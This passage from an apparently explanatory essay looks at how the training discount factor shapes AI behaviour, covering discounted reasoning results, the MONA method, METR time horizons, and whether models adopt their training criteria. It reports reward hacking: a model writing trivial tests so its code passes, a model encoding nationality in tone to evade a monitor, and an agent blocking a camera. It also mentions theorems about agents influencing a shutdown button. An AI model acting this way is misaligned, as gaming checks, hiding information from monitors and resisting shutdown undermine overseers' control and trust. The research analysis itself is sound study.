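| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
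| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened responses by 13% to 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. Accuracy changed little partly because of how the researchers chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest responses. This didn't guarantee similar accuracy on the test problems, however. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

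The theory doesn't predict the large gains on AMC 2023. A policy that is optimal without discounting already has the highest possible chance of success, so discounting can't improve on it. If the gains are real, the undiscounted training must have stopped short of its own optimum. (The gain for Phi-4 on AIME 2025 is less impressive than it looks, since that contest has 30 problems and the difference is 1.6 of them.)

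So these models learned to reach an answer in fewer tokens. At most, this shows a preference for shorter reasoning, and we can't infer from it how the models would choose between a benefit today and a larger one next month.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite extreme from averaging, where γ is 0. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. A system that learns only from the immediate reward has no incentive to set up later ones.

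Such a system would normally be too short-sighted to be useful. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore adds a reward for how useful an overseer expects each action to be later on. The system learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval.

This can produce very patient behaviour. If the approval equalled 0.99 times the value of the next state for an agent with γ = 0.99, the system would choose exactly as that agent does. In the example of Q, S and W, Q would score 10 + 99 = 109 and S would score 0 + 198 = 198, so the system would pick S. Without approval it would pick Q, which gives a reward of 10 immediately. The training discount is 0 in both cases, so it can't measure how far-sighted the resulting behaviour is.

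Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited an action with the rewards that came later.

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

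Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9, and the code written next earns 1 with simple tests and 0.5 with thorough ones. The total discounted reward is 0.9 + γ for simple tests and 0.9 + 0.5γ for thorough ones, so simple tests are better at every positive γ. At γ = 0, as in MONA, the two tie. MONA therefore removes the reason to write simple tests without adding a reason to write thorough ones, and which kind the model writes depends on its existing tendencies.

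In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised this. The model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

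The third environment is the most useful for studying time, because the researchers could vary the horizon. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by first pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Blocking the camera is only a means to more reward. With good approval, an agent that optimised a single step did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

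Discounting would have a similar effect. Suppose the honest plan delivers one box at step 5, and blocking the camera delivers boxes at steps 12 and 20. If we ignore the small penalty for each step, blocking is better when γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ > 1, which is true when γ is above about 0.936.

This is direct evidence that instrumental behaviour can increase with the horizon, but it comes from a toy problem. The main results use value iteration, a method that computes the best policy exactly, so they show what is optimal more than what a large model would learn. The two language-model environments have only two steps each.

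### What one-step training costs

A MONA system almost always earns less reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it doesn't maximise total reward. This helps when the extra reward would come from cheating, but it is a drawback when a strategy is good and the overseer can't see why. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. MONA would struggle to teach such a move. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

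The approval must also come from the overseer's judgement of a plan, not from the plan's results. In the loan environment, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating came back because using measured outcomes had made the immediate reward include the later rewards again.

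MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The coding model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right outputs. The system still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, whether or not the action is good.

### Long tasks don't require patience

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates their 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a figure of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025. Horizons have grown exponentially, and METR found no sign of the growth slowing. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks, most of which involve software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment,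 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise report that public models' abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

METR explains that this horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, so despite the name it has little to do with discounting. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than humans.

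Even a system that actually worked for days on one task could be impatient. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps, and every alternative gives 0. An agent with γ = 0.5 values the task at 0.5 to the power 1,000, which is tiny but above 0, so it does the task. Its impatience would only show if it had to accept a negative reward along the way or turn down an earlier reward. METR's tests don't offer the model a competing reward for stopping early, so a high score is evidence of skill and persistence but puts no useful limit on γ.

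Conversely, an agent could care about the distant future as much as the present and still be unable to debug a program.

The time horizon estimates are themselves uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.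 These doubts are about the systems' capability, so resolving them wouldn't tell us how patient the systems are.

### Does a system adopt the criterion it was trained with?

A common objection to inferring a system's patience from its training objective is that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. In a typical method, the model produces an answer, and the algorithm makes each action in it more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. The reward and γ set the size and direction of these changes. The procedure does not require the model to represent either of them or to have reward as a goal.

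For example, suppose MONA training produces two models that both write thorough tests. The first model's goal is to get the overseer's approval now, while the second's is for the software to be working in ten years. If they write the same tests, they receive the same rewards, so the training cannot favour one over the other. The second model discounts the future very little, even though the algorithm used γ = 0. A third model might write thorough tests out of habit, without weighing future outcomes at all.

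Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, saying that MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps but doesn't guarantee that the system won't do so. They cite Ngo (2020), who questioned the value of short-sighted training because a model might learn to pursue longer-term aims anyway. If developers give a model a character by other means, that character may also lead it to do things the training never rewarded.

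For example, in one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so mentioning nationality increased the model's reward. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept hiding it in the tone of the text. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this limited what it tried and therefore what it learned.

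The training criterion still matters despite this objection. In all three MONA environments, changing the horizon changed the behaviour, even though the step-by-step rewards stayed the same. The horizon affects which actions the training reinforces, and so how the system behaves in situations like those it was trained on. But we can't assume that a system will weigh outcomes the same way in other situations, especially outcomes that arrive after the point where its training episodes ended.

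That is a serious gap for the theorems about power and shutdown, because they concern the agent's own patience. For instance, Thornley's result that patient agents give up more to influence a shutdown button depends on how the agent trades earlier for later utility, whatever γ its developers used. The usual training objective for language models gives no weight to the years after an episode. If such a model cares about those years, it must have learned to from something other than how the objective treats time, such as the human writing it was first trained on.

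A direct test could use the economists' method for inferring γ, changing only the delay or risk before a reward. Researchers would have to specify whether the delay is in tokens, turns or days, since a system could be impatient about one and not another. They would also have to give the system real choices, because what a model writes about patience may not match what it does. Neither the MONA experiments nor those on discounted reasoning included such a test, so they show how the training horizon affects behaviour but not how patient the resulting systems are.
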